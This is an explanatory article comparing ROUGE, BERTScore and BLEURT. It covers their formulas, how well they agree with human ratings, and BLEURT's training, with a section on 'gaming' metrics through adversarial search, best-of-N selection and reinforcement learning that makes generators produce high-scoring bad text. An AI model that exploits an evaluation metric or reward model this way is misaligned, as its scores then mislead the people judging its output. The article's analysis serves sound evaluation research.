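# BLEURT and the gaming of text-quality metrics: do learned scores hold up better than ROUGE?

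## Scoring a summary against a reference, and how a score is gamed

BLEURT is an automatic metric that compares a machine-written sentence with one a person wrote for the same purpose and outputs a score meant to track quality. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) built it at Google Research by training a neural network to predict the rating a human judge would give. ROUGE, long the default in summarisation, is a much cruder metric that counts the words two texts share. BERTScore, which came out a year before BLEURT, compares words by the vectors a language model assigns to them.

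The text under evaluation is the *candidate*, and the human-written text is the *reference*. All three metrics are meant to approximate human judgments, and all three can become unreliable when a developer writes or chooses text, or trains a model, to score well on them. It is hard to tell whether BLEURT holds up better than ROUGE, partly because most experiments that test BLEURT under these conditions concern machine translation, while ROUGE is mainly a summarisation metric. Results from one task may not carry over to the other.

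Developers rely on automatic scores because human ratings are slow and expensive. Sellam and colleagues note that crowdsourced rating takes too long for daily model development. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) collected 12,800 annotations by having eight people rate each summary from 16 systems on 100 news articles. The articles came from CNN/DailyMail, a standard summarisation dataset whose test set holds 11,490 articles. Rating one system's summaries of all of them, with eight raters each, would take about 92,000 annotations, and a developer may want a new score for every version of a model. Mu and Lim (2022), in *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring*, cite a survey in which more than 90% of papers on neural text generation relied mainly on automatic scores, and about half used nothing else.

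### ROUGE

ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) dates from 2004 and comes in several variants. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words. Write $b(n, t)$ for the bag of all runs of $n$ consecutive words in a text $t$, where a bag is a set that keeps duplicates. For a candidate $c$ and a reference $r$, the form in common use today is

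$$\text{ROUGE-}n = \frac{2\,|b(n,c)\cap b(n,r)|}{|b(n,c)|+|b(n,r)|}$$

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the candidate's word runs that occur in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's word runs that occur in the candidate). ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

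$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2\,|\text{LCS}(c,r)|}{|c|+|r|}$$

All three run from 0 to 1. Papers usually multiply by 100, so "half a ROUGE point" means 0.005.

The reference "the council approved the new budget on Monday" and the candidate "the council rejected the new budget on Monday" each have eight words. Seven of them match, counting both copies of "the", so ROUGE-1 is 7/8. Those seven words are also the longest common subsequence, so ROUGE-L is 7/8 too. Changing the verb breaks two of the seven adjacent word pairs, so ROUGE-2 is 5/7. The candidate scores high on all three even though it reports the opposite of what happened. Another candidate, "councillors passed this year's spending plan", is a decent paraphrase, but it scores 0 on all three because it has no words in common with the reference.

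*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example for BLEU and METEOR, two other word-matching metrics. Against the reference "people like foreign cars", both metrics score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second sentence matches the reference's meaning. ROUGE-1 ranks them in the same order, with 4/9 for the first and 1/4 for the second.

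Summarisers do make errors like the reversed verb. Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, read 200 summaries from systems that write their own sentences and found factual errors in 60 of them. One summary described a teacher opening fire at a school, when in the article the teacher had tackled the gunman. ROUGE is computed without the article, so it can penalise a false statement only through the words that differ from the reference, and there may be very few of those.

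### BERTScore

Zhang and colleagues still matched the candidate against the reference, but they no longer required the words to be identical. Their metric first uses a pretrained language model to turn every token (a word or part of one) in each text into a vector. The default model for English is RoBERTa-large, a close relative of BERT, after which the metric is named. The vectors are called *contextual embeddings* because they depend on the surrounding words, so "bank" gets different vectors in a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans.

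The metric then compares every reference token with every candidate token by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. The matching is greedy. Each token takes its most similar partner in the other text, even if another token has already taken that partner. Averaging these best similarities over the reference gives recall, and averaging them over the candidate gives precision. With every vector scaled to length one,

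$$R=\frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{x\in r}\max_{y\in c}x^{\top}y,\qquad P=\frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{y\in c}\max_{x\in r}x^{\top}y,\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $x$ runs over the reference vectors and $y$ over the candidate vectors. An option gives rare words more weight. According to PyPI's *BERTScore* page, the software leaves that option off by default because the gain was inconsistent. With the default English model it also cuts off any text beyond 510 tokens, which is a real limit for long summaries.

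BERTScore gives almost everything a high score. *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, an undated note by three of the metric's authors, reports that scores from RoBERTa-large often fall between 0.85 and 0.95, although the scale in principle runs from -1 to 1. Zhang and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that the geometry of the embeddings causes this.

Work on that geometry supports them. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that word vectors occupy a narrow cone in almost every layer of three language models. In the last layer of GPT-2, two random words have an average cosine close to 1, whereas the average would be 0 if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the effect to a handful of "rogue dimensions". In two layers of XLNet, one of the 768 dimensions accounts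 for more than 99% of the expected similarity between random words.

These dimensions also affect which words look similar. When Timkey and van Schijndel deleted one dimension from BERT's eleventh layer, the similarities computed from the remaining dimensions explained less than 5% of the variance in the original similarities. They studied smaller models than RoBERTa-large, BERTScore's default, so their figures do not apply directly to it. Describing the space as a cone is also a simplification. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) cites later work in which the space breaks into clusters, each more evenly spread than the whole space appears to be.

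The authors' remedy for the crowding is *baseline rescaling*. They pair up sentences at random from a large corpus, compute BERTScore on these unrelated pairs, and call the average $b$. A raw score $X$ then becomes

$$\hat{X}=\frac{X-b}{1-b}$$

so that unrelated text lands near 0 and a perfect match stays at 1. The sample files on the PyPI page get a raw F1 of 0.959 and a rescaled F1 of 0.759, which implies a baseline of about 0.83. At that baseline a raw gap of 0.01 turns into a gap of about 0.06. On a set of German-to-English translations, the average drops from 0.9311 to 0.5758. The numbers become easier to read and nothing else changes. The formula is a straight line, so whatever ranked first before rescaling still ranks first afterwards, including any text that had no business ranking first.

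The council sentence shows that BERTScore keeps much of ROUGE's weakness. Suppose the seven shared words match perfectly, and "rejected" is no closer to "approved" than the baseline $b$. Precision and recall are then both $(7+b)/8$, which rescales to exactly 7/8, the ROUGE-1 score. Verbs with opposite meanings appear in similar contexts and tend to have similar vectors, so the actual similarity is probably higher than $b$, which raises the score. The new verb also slightly shifts the vectors of its neighbours, which lowers it. Either way, averaging over tokens gives the word that reverses the meaning only about an eighth of the weight. BERTScore improves on ROUGE for the paraphrase, because it can match "passed" with "approved" and "plan" with "budget".

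### Fixed, embedding-based and learned metrics

A *fixed metric*, such as ROUGE or BLEU, applies a written rule and has no trained part. BLEU, for years the standard metric in machine translation, measures what share of the candidate's word runs, usually up to four words long, appear in the reference, and penalises very short candidates.

An *embedding-based metric* applies a written matching rule to vectors from a pretrained language model, as BERTScore does. Mu and Lim call BERTScore neural but untrained, meaning that nobody fitted it to human ratings. This is nearly true, except that the network layer it reads was chosen by checking agreement with human ratings on a 2016 translation dataset.

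A *learned metric* is a model trained on human ratings to output a quality score. One example is BLEURT, which Sellam and colleagues trained first on millions of artificially altered sentences and then on human ratings. Another is COMET, a translation metric that takes the source sentence as input along with the candidate and the reference.

Some metrics don't fit neatly into one of these categories. BARTScore uses the probability that BART, a pretrained text-to-text model, assigns to one text given another, without human ratings or vector matching. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) sorts summarisation metrics into rule-based, embedding-based and end-to-end, and adds a category for metrics that rely on large language models. Metrics also differ in whether they need a reference. A *reference-free metric* scores the candidate using only the source text, which translation researchers call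 quality estimation.

Zhang and colleagues, who developed BERTScore, objected that learned metrics need expensive human judgments and may generalise poorly to new domains. They considered it an advantage that BERTScore's underlying model was not optimised for any one evaluation task. Sellam and colleagues, who developed BLEURT, accepted much of this and wrote that a metric trained on ratings from 2015 might fail to distinguish between the best systems of 2019. But they argued that a trained metric can fit human ratings more closely and can learn properties such as fluency or faithfulness, which no matching rule contains. They designed BLEURT's training to reduce the risk of such failures.

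The families also differ in how easily a person can spot their weaknesses. Mu and Lim remark that even a novice can work out how to raise a ROUGE score, because the formula is public. BERTScore's matching rule is also public, but its vectors come from a large network, so Mu and Lim used a program to search for text that would exploit them. A learned metric has no readable scoring rule. This makes it harder to fool by hand but doesn't hinder a search program or a training run, which need only the score.

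### Agreement with human ratings

Researchers judge a metric by its correlation with human ratings, which they compute at two levels. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) defines both. For *system-level* correlation, researchers average each system's metric scores and human ratings over all documents, then correlate the two lists of averages. A high value means the metric ranks systems roughly as people would. For *summary-level* correlation (called segment-level in translation research), they compare summaries of the same document to see whether those with higher scores also get better ratings. Averaging hides noise in individual scores, so a metric can rank systems well even if it is unreliable on single summaries.

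The usual statistic is Kendall's tau. Take every pair of systems, let $P$ be the number of pairs that the metric and the judges put in the same order, and let $Q$ be the number they put in opposite orders. Without ties,

$$\tau=\frac{P-Q}{P+Q}$$

A tau of 1 means full agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and -1 means a reversed ranking. A tau of 0.4 means the two rankings agree on 70% of pairs.

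Fabbri and colleagues computed system-level tau on CNN/DailyMail summaries, using 11 references per article and expert ratings of 16 systems. The experts rated coherence (whether the sentences build on one another), consistency (whether the facts match the article), fluency and relevance.

| Metric | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
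| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Length of copied passages | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

BERTScore shows no clear advantage over ROUGE-1 for summarisation here, although it did very well on translation and image captions in the paper that introduced it. On German-to-English translation in 2018, its system-level Pearson correlation was 0.999, against 0.971 for BLEU.

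The last row of the table gives the average length of the passages that a summary copies word for word from the article. This statistic tracks the experts' consistency ratings better than ROUGE-1 or BERTScore F1, because a system that copies the article seldom contradicts it. Nobody would adopt it as a measure of quality, since pasting in the whole article would maximise it. A metric's correlation with human ratings is measured on text that nobody wrote to score well on that metric, and it may not hold for text written to raise the score.

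The estimates are also rough. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, cite a 95% confidence interval of -0.09 to 0.84 for ROUGE-2's correlation on the same ratings. They noticed that the usual calculation includes many easy pairs, in which one system is plainly better. When they kept only pairs of systems less than half a ROUGE-1 point apart, ROUGE-1's correlation with human rankings fell to nearly zero. The papers they surveyed reported an average improvement of half a point on CNN/DailyMail.

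Two of the systems that Fabbri and colleagues tested had nearly the same ROUGE-1 score but very different expert ratings. LEAD-3, which copies the first three sentences of the article, scored 39.94, and Improve-abs, which writes its own sentences, scored 39.85. Experts rated LEAD-3 at 4.16 out of 5 for coherence and 4.98 for consistency, compared with 2.28 and 3.27 for Improve-abs. Improve-abs scored slightly higher on BERTScore.

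ROUGE agrees less with people on individual summaries. Kryściński and colleagues collected ratings for 13 systems on 100 articles. With one reference, ROUGE's Pearson correlations with the four human ratings were 0.03 to 0.08, and adding references did not help. When they compared rankings of the systems instead, tau rose to about 0.3. All these figures come from summarisers from 2019 or earlier, and a metric's agreement with people could well be different on today's much stronger systems.

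### What gaming is

*Gaming* means raising a metric's score without a matching rise in quality. Intent does not matter. A researcher who assembles nonsense to embarrass a metric is gaming it, and so is a training run that drifts towards high-scoring bad prose while everyone involved hopes for good summaries. Mu and Lim write the extreme case as an inequality. A metric $\gamma$ fails on an article with reference $r$ if

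$$\gamma(\text{far worse summary},\,r) > \gamma(\text{better summary},\,r)$$

A metric can be gamed at three levels. At the first, someone builds the text directly, by hand or with a search program, and it need not resemble anything a summariser would write. Mu and Lim deliberately used broken sentences against ROUGE so that no human evaluation would be needed to confirm that the text was bad. An attack like this proves that the metric can be fooled, but gives little idea of how often that happens in ordinary use.

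Selection is a milder form of pressure. In *best-of-N*, a developer has a generator write several candidates for the same source and keeps the one that the metric scores highest. Without a reference, the developer can use *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, which scores each candidate against all the others and keeps the one with the highest average. Selection can only return text that the generator would have produced anyway, which limits the damage, but the limit rises with the number of candidates.

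Training can raise scores beyond what the original generator was likely to reach. The developer adjusts the generator over many steps to make high-scoring text more likely, and it can end up producing text that it would almost never have produced before. A learned metric used for training or selection is called a *reward model*. Mu and Lim point out that reinforcement learning against a metric may yield a high score, but people still have to read the output to find out how bad it is.

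A metric's correlation with human ratings affects how easily it can be gamed. Suppose that metric scores and human ratings for the possible summaries of one article follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. If selection picks a summary $k$ standard deviations above average on the metric, its expected human rating is only $\rho k$ standard deviations above average. At a correlation of 0.5, half the apparent gain is real. At 0.07, the figure Kryściński and colleagues found for ROUGE-1 and relevance, only 7% is real, though they measured that correlation across articles and not within one. The calculation depends on the correlation between summaries of the same article, so a metric that ranks whole systems well may still be a poor tool for choosing among candidates. The normal distribution is also an optimistic assumption, because the relation between score and quality can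 flatten or turn downward at the extreme scores that search and training reach.

The opposite fault to inflating scores is *over-penalisation*, in which a metric lowers its score for a small change by more than human judges do. ROUGE-1 shows both faults on the council sentence. Replacing "approved" with "rejected" gives 7/8, which is far too high. Replacing it with "passed" also gives 7/8, although most readers would deduct nothing. Both faults reduce correlation with human ratings, so a correlation figure doesn't show which one a metric has. Optimising for the metric will find text that scores too high, if any exists, but won't favour good text that scores too low. Over-penalisation still does harm, because it steers a generator away from sound wording and lowers the scores of systems that paraphrase. A metric can have one fault without the other, so an experiment that lowers scores by making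 small edits provides no evidence about whether anyone can inflate them.

### A fair comparison

To test whether BLEURT resists gaming better than ROUGE, an experimenter has to optimize equally hard against both, using the same generator, the same source texts, and the same number of candidates or training steps. Raw point gains can't be compared across metrics, because a gain of 0.01 is trivial in ROUGE and large in unrescaled BERTScore. Popularity also skews the published record. Mu and Lim attacked ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore because these were the most frequently used, so a lack of published attacks on a metric does not show that it resists gaming.

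People also need to check the results. Scoring the output with a second metric is cheaper, but that metric may miss the same errors as the first. BLEURT, for example, was trained partly to predict ROUGE and BERTScore values. When the same metric or a related one is used both to shape the outputs and to judge them, the scores come out too favourable, a problem called *metric interference*.

Human checks can also be unreliable. Fabbri and colleagues had crowd workers and experts rate the same summaries and found almost no correlation between the two groups' scores. In one example, about a royal guard who slipped on a manhole cover, experts gave a well-written summary 5.0 for consistency and a factually muddled one 2.0, while crowd workers gave them 3.8 and 3.4. A third summary repeated itself ("camera camera camera"). Experts gave it 1.7 for fluency, while the crowd gave it 2.8, against 3.4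 for the well-written one. The experts also agreed poorly with each other at first. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.41, and it rose to 0.71 only after they reviewed their disagreements in a second round. A generator trained to score well on a metric may well produce muddled facts and repeated phrases, and quick, cheap ratings could miss many of them.

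## How BLEURT is trained to predict human ratings

Google trained BLEURT on human ratings of machine translations. WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, collects such ratings every year and runs a Metrics Shared Task, in which researchers compete to build the metric that agrees best with the raters. Google Research explains on its BLEURT project page that most raters judged how adequately a translation expressed the meaning of the reference. Their ratings also correlated closely with fluency, so a BLEURT score reflects both. Google trained none of the public versions on ratings of summaries.

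### From two sentences to one number

In the earlier council example, the candidate and reference sentences have eight words each, with "rejected" in the candidate and "approved" in the reference. BLEURT's software splits both sentences into tokens, joins them into one sequence and adds three special tokens. If every word is a single token, the sequence has 8 + 8 + 3 = 19 tokens. The vector for one of the special tokens, CLS (for "classification"), is meant to represent the whole sequence rather than a single word.

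BERT processes the sequence in layers, each of which recomputes every token's vector from the vectors of all the tokens. The larger of the two models that Sellam and colleagues tested has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers. Because both sentences are in the same sequence, "approved" can affect the vector of "rejected" from the first layer on. BERTScore instead runs its language model on each sentence separately and then compares the resulting vectors.

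BLEURT then discards every final vector except the one for CLS and applies a linear layer to it:

$$\hat{y}=W\,v_{\text{CLS}}(r,c)+b$$

Here $W$ holds one weight for each of the 1,024 numbers, $b$ is a constant, and $\hat{y}$ is the score.

This formula does not confine the score to a fixed range. WMT standardises each annotator's ratings to correct for strict and lenient annotators, and the original BLEURT is trained to predict these standardised values. In its 2020 documentation, Google Research advised users to compare scores with each other and not to interpret a single score by itself. In an example from the BLEURT wrapper distributed by Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine-learning software, two candidates identical to their references score 1.03 and 1.04. Unlike ROUGE, which stops at 1, BLEURT has no maximum score, so a candidate could in principle outscore an exact copy of the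 reference.

ROUGE-1 and BERTScore average over words, which dilutes the effect of the changed verb. BLEURT has no such averaging rule, so a single word can decide the score if training has made the network sensitive to it. But BLEURT, like ROUGE, scores a summary without access to the article.

Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, sort translation metrics by which parts are trained. The three metrics here differ in the same way.

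| | ROUGE | BERTScore | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it compares | Runs of words | Token vectors, computed separately for each text | Both texts together, inside one network |
| Trained parts | None | A language model, without human ratings | A language model and a linear layer, with human ratings |
| Training data | None | Ordinary text | Ordinary text, synthetic sentence pairs, human ratings |
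| Can a person read off the reason for a score? | Yes, from the shared words | Partly, from the matched tokens and their similarities | No |

### The synthetic sentence pairs

The original BLEURT went through three stages of training. In the first, BERT's own pretraining, the network learned to fill in missing words in ordinary text. Sellam and colleagues started from a public copy of BERT, so they didn't have to run this stage themselves.

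BLEURT's developers tested training the model directly on human ratings, but ratings are scarce. For the 2017 shared task, they had 5,360 rated pairs to train on. Sellam and Parikh (2020), in *Evaluating Natural Language Generation with BLEURT*, put the whole WMT collection at about 260,000 ratings, all of news text, and called direct training on such data brittle. The developers therefore added a stage before the human ratings, in which they trained the model on millions of sentence pairs that no person had rated.

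To make the pairs, Sellam and colleagues took 1.8 million segments from Wikipedia as stand-in references and altered them automatically, which gave about 6.5 million stand-in candidates. They had considered existing collections of sentence pairs, but suspected that these lacked the mistakes text generators make, such as omissions and nonsensical substitutions. They used three methods:

- **Mask-filling.** A program blanks out up to 15 tokens, either scattered through the segment or in one continuous stretch, and BERT fills the gaps. The new sentence should still read fluently, but it may mean something else. The council candidate is the sort of sentence that could result if the program blanked out "approved".
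- **Back-translation.** A translation model turns the segment into another language and back into English. Most of the meaning should survive in different words, and where it doesn't, the error is one that a real translation system made.
- **Word dropping.** For about 30% of the sentences made by the other two methods, a program deletes a random number of words, up to the whole sentence. The aim was to prepare BLEURT for systems that output nothing or stop halfway.

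To fill the masked gaps with BERT, Sellam and colleagues used beam search, which compares several partial fillings instead of just taking the most likely token for each gap. They did this partly to avoid repeated tokens, such as a string of commas. The synthetic data therefore probably contains few repetitions like "camera camera camera", although a summariser optimised to score well may produce them.

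### Nine things to predict

Sellam and colleagues used existing metrics and models to compute several labels for each synthetic pair. They then trained the network to predict all the labels at once, which they counted as nine tasks.

| Target | Tasks | What the network predicts |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 1 | The BLEU score of the pair |
| ROUGE | 1 | Precision, recall and F1 |
| BERTScore | 1 | Precision, recall and F1 |
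| Back-translation likelihood | 4 | How probable each sentence is as a round-trip translation of the other, through French and through German |
| Entailment | 1 | The probabilities that the reference implies the candidate, contradicts it, or does neither |
| Back-translation flag | 1 | Whether back-translation or mask-filling produced the candidate |

So ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore, the metrics that BLEURT was meant to improve on, are themselves among its training targets.

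The likelihood tasks measure whether two sentences mean the same. For the route through French, the target is

$$\tau=\frac{\log P(c\mid r)}{|c|},\qquad P(c\mid r)=\sum_{f}P_{\text{fr}\to\text{en}}(c\mid f)\;P_{\text{en}\to\text{fr}}(f\mid r)$$

where $f$ runs over all possible French sentences and $|c|$ is the number of tokens in the candidate. Nobody can compute that sum, so Sellam and colleagues kept only the most probable French translation $f^*$ and treated its probability as 1. This leaves $P(c\mid r)\approx P_{\text{fr}\to\text{en}}(c\mid f^*)$. In words, they translated the reference into French and asked how likely a translation model was to turn the French into the candidate. A paraphrase such as "councillors passed this year's spending plan" can do reasonably well on this measure even though its ROUGE score is 0.

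The entailment targets come from a version of BERT trained to classify sentence pairs. If that classifier works as intended, it assigns the council pair a high probability of contradiction. The pair's ROUGE target is also high, since nearly all the words match. BLEURT has to predict both targets from one CLS vector, so the vector needs to carry information about shared words and about conflicting meanings. BLEURT learns from the human ratings how to combine the two into a quality score.

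Each task $k$ has its own linear layer on top of the CLS vector and its own loss $\ell_k$. For numerical targets the loss is the squared error divided by the number of values, so that ROUGE's three numbers don't count three times:

$$\ell_k=\frac{\lVert\tau_k-\hat{\tau}_k\rVert^2}{|\tau_k|}$$

Entailment and the back-translation flag use cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The total over $M$ synthetic pairs is a weighted sum:

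$$\ell_{\text{synthetic}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{9}\gamma_k\,\ell_k^{(m)}$$

Sellam and colleagues chose the weights $\gamma_k$ by grid search, trying many combinations and keeping the one whose final metric agreed best with held-out ratings from 2017. To keep the grid small, they divided the tasks into three groups and used one weight for each group. The first group was BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, the second was the four likelihoods, and the third was entailment and the flag.

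This stage ran for 800,000 steps of 32 pairs each, or about four passes over the synthetic data. Most of the benefit came in the first half.

### Fine-tuning on ratings

In the last stage the network trains on real translations with human ratings $y_i$. The loss is the mean squared error,

$$\ell_{\text{ratings}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2$$

and training adjusts all of BERT's parameters along with the linear layer. It took 40,000 steps. Every 1,500 steps Sellam and colleagues checked the model on held-out ratings, and they kept the best version.

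When similar pairs received different ratings, the network minimizes squared error by predicting the average rating. This average is a sensible estimate of quality for the kinds of text that people rated. The loss doesn't constrain scores for text unlike anything in the training data, so those scores depend on how the network extrapolates.

The synthetic stage helped most where ratings were scarce. On the 2017 data, its largest gain was 7.4 points of Kendall's tau (where 100 is full agreement), for one language pair with the smaller model. On the 2018 and 2019 data, which had 9,492 and 147,691 training ratings, the largest gain was 2.1 points. Sellam and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller training set in 2017.

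### Did ROUGE help as a teacher?

To find out which of the nine tasks were useful, Sellam and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to measure what each contributes. They used the 2017 translation data for two kinds of run. In some runs, they used a single type of target in the synthetic stage and compared the result with a BLEURT that had skipped that stage. In the others, they used every target except one.

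As training targets, BERTScore, entailment and the back-translation likelihoods each raised agreement with the human ratings, and removing them lowered it. BLEU and ROUGE had the opposite effect. A BLEURT trained to predict ROUGE in the synthetic stage did worse than one that skipped the stage. Sellam and colleagues concluded that training on targets that agree poorly with human ratings can make the metric worse.

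They nevertheless kept both BLEU and ROUGE. They wrote that dropping them might slightly improve results on the 2017 translation data but might do harm on future tasks where these metrics do agree with human judgment, and they left the question open. Summarisation could be such a task. In the ratings that Fabbri and colleagues collected, ROUGE-1 tracked the experts' consistency scores far better than BERTScore did. The weight search could not have settled the question either, because BLEU and ROUGE shared a weight with BERTScore, and lowering it would also have reduced the influence of a target that helped.

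The ablation measured agreement with raters, not how closely the finished BLEURT still follows ROUGE. That matters when someone uses BLEURT to check a summariser trained to maximise ROUGE. Fine-tuning replaces the ROUGE target with human ratings, but it starts from a network already trained for hundreds of thousands of steps to estimate word overlap, so BLEURT may still partly favour text with high overlap.

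### What "robust" means in the title

In the full title of the BLEURT paper, "robust metrics" means metrics that stay accurate when the text being scored differs from the training data, not metrics that are hard to fool. Sellam and Parikh describe two such differences that can make a learned metric less accurate. *Domain drift* occurs when the text comes from a different field than the training pairs, for example from medicine instead of news. *Quality drift* occurs when the systems being evaluated are better than those whose output people rated.

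Neither kind of drift involves anyone trying to raise the score. To cope with drift, a metric must keep its errors small on typical text from a new source, but it could do that and still badly overrate a few rare sentences that a search program would find. Sellam and colleagues made a similar distinction, noting that other researchers alter sentences to build adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail, and calling that work orthogonal to their own.

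#### The quality-drift experiment

To simulate quality drift, Sellam and colleagues trained BLEURT on bad translations and tested it on good ones. They used the 2017 WMT data, where each translation had 15 ratings and the averages were therefore very reliable. They sorted the translations into ten equal bins by rating, with bin 1 the worst, and kept a translation from bin $B$ with probability

$$p_{\text{train}}=\frac{1}{B^{\alpha}},\qquad p_{\text{test}}=\frac{1}{(11-B)^{\alpha}}$$

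The *skew factor* $\alpha$ sets the severity, and they varied it separately for training and testing. At 0, all translations are kept. At 3.0, the highest value they tried, the training set keeps every translation from the worst bin, one in eight from the next bin, and one in a thousand from the best. That left 11.9% of the 5,344 training records, or about 640. By the formula, roughly five in six of them should come from the worst bin.

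As expected, all the metrics agreed less with human ratings as the test set skewed towards good translations, since these are harder to rank than a mixture of good and bad ones. Skewed training data hurt BLEURT badly when it was trained without the synthetic stage. At a training skew of 1.0 it was already worse than BERTScore, and from 1.5 on it was worse than sentence-level BLEU. With the synthetic stage, BLEURT fell below these baselines only at 3.0.

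This is good evidence that the synthetic stage works as intended, but the experiment has limitations. Raising the skew also shrinks the training set, so the experiment mixes the effect of biased ratings with the effect of having fewer of them. The BERTScore baseline used BERT-large rather than the default RoBERTa-large, which agrees better with raters and would have been harder to beat. The good translations in the test set were also ordinary output from 2017 systems, which nobody had selected for high BLEURT scores.

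#### Later tests of drift

By 2023, quality drift had happened in practice. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) tested BLEURT-20, a newer version of BLEURT, on English-to-German translations from that year's shared task. Among translations of the same source, its rank correlation with expert scores was 0.449, but this fell to 0.220 when only translations without major errors were included. BLEU and BERTScore also lost more than half of their correlation, falling to 0.146 and 0.134, so BLEURT-20 still did better than either, though its correlation was now weak. Some of the drop is unavoidable, because many good translations receive nearly the same expert score.

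The record on domain drift is worse. Sellam and colleagues had an encouraging result on WebNLG, a dataset of short descriptions that systems generate from database facts. After the synthetic stage and training on translation ratings, BLEURT roughly matched BERTScore without any WebNLG ratings. But Zouhar and colleagues gathered about 25,000 expert judgments of biomedical translations in 11 language pairs and found that metrics fine-tuned on ratings, as BLEURT is, lost much of their advantage over word-matching metrics, while BERTScore and similar metrics kept most of theirs.

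Their follow-up experiments, which used COMET rather than BLEURT, suggest that the fine-tuning is the cause. Training the underlying language model further on biomedical text improved BERTScore but not COMET. Adding 1,000 biomedical ratings to COMET's fine-tuning data raised its tau from 0.287 to 0.313. COMET was still the best metric on the biomedical text in absolute terms, and these findings may not generalise because they come from only one domain.

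*Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), a much smaller study, supports the same conclusion. It covers translations of texts by the ancient Greek physician Galen, which are very different from modern news. BERTScore correlated with human scores at 0.75, ROUGE-L at 0.34 and BLEURT at 0.32. But COMET, which is also trained on human ratings, did fairly well, so that training can't fully explain BLEURT's low correlation.

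### BLEURT-20

The original BLEURT handles only English. Sellam, Pu and colleagues (*Learning to Evaluate Translation Beyond English*, 2020) considered repeating the synthetic stage in other languages to build a multilingual version, but early experiments were inconclusive. They noticed that models trained on ratings in several languages often beat models trained on one, possibly because there was more data. So they dropped the synthetic stage and fine-tuned a multilingual BERT directly on all the ratings they had.

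BLEURT-20, which Google has recommended since October 2021, follows the same approach on a larger scale. It starts from RemBERT, a multilingual relative of BERT with 32 layers and 579 million parameters. According to *BLEURT Checkpoints*, a page of the project's documentation, Google fine-tuned it on about 430,000 rated pairs from 2015 to 2019 and about 160,000 synthetic ones. The synthetic pairs are much simpler than the Wikipedia alterations. The candidate is either a copy of the reference ("perfect") or a string of random tokens ("catastrophic"). These pairs give the scale two fixed points. Google Research describes scores as running roughly from 0 for random output to 1 for perfect output, with some falling outside that range.

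As documented, BLEURT-20's training includes no ROUGE, BLEU or BERTScore targets, so the concern that BLEURT has inherited ROUGE's preferences applies to the original English models. The catastrophic pairs also teach BLEURT-20 to give random gibberish a low score, but the training data contains no examples of tokens that a search program has picked to raise the score.

#### Smaller versions

BLEURT-20 is slow. It takes about 80 minutes to score 1,000 pairs without a graphics processor and 3.8 minutes with one, though grouping sentences of similar length speeds it up considerably. This is tolerable for scoring a test set once. But minimum Bayes risk decoding with 100 candidates requires 9,900 comparisons for a single source sentence, which takes well over half an hour at 3.8 minutes per 1,000 pairs.

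Pu, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Compact Metrics for MT*, shrank the model by *distillation*, in which a small "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher". Human ratings are scarce, but a teacher can score any amount of text. They created more than 80 million sentence pairs by altering Wikipedia sentences in 13 languages with the same three methods as before. The large model scored the pairs, and they trained students with 3, 6 and 12 layers on those scores. They also trained separate students for groups of related languages, so that no student had to handle every language. The 12-layer students reached 92.6% of the teacher's agreement with raters and had less than a third of its parameters.

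Google published three smaller models trained to reproduce BLEURT-20's scores, named BLEURT-20-D12, D6 and D3 for their number of layers. D3 scores 1,000 pairs in under three minutes without a graphics processor, but it is clearly less accurate than BLEURT-20. The smaller models' speed makes them attractive for selecting outputs and training generators, which may require millions of scores. But they also learn BLEURT-20's errors, so BLEURT-20 is not an independent judge of text selected with D12.

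### The limit on length

BLEURT cuts off input beyond a maximum number of tokens, which is 512 for BLEURT-20 and either 128 or 512 for the original models, depending on the version. The limit covers the reference, the candidate and three special tokens together, so a limit of 512 leaves 509 tokens for the two texts, or about 254 each if they are equally long. BERTScore's limit of 510 applies to each text separately.

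Single translated sentences seldom come near these limits, but summaries can. With a limit of 128 tokens, a summary and a reference of 80 tokens each would together lose 35 tokens, and the lost text has no effect on the score. If truncation removes the end of the candidate, a false or garbled last sentence does not lower the score, so training a summariser against such a metric would not reward it for finishing well. Correct statements in the candidate may also have nothing to match if truncation removes the end of the reference.

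The default settings make this more likely. Unless the user names a version, the Hugging Face wrapper loads the 12-layer English model with the 128-token limit. Google's software defaults to a tiny test model that Google Research calls very inaccurate and advises against using. Each version is a separate model with its own scale, so a paper that reports "BLEURT" without naming the version could have used any of several quite different metrics.

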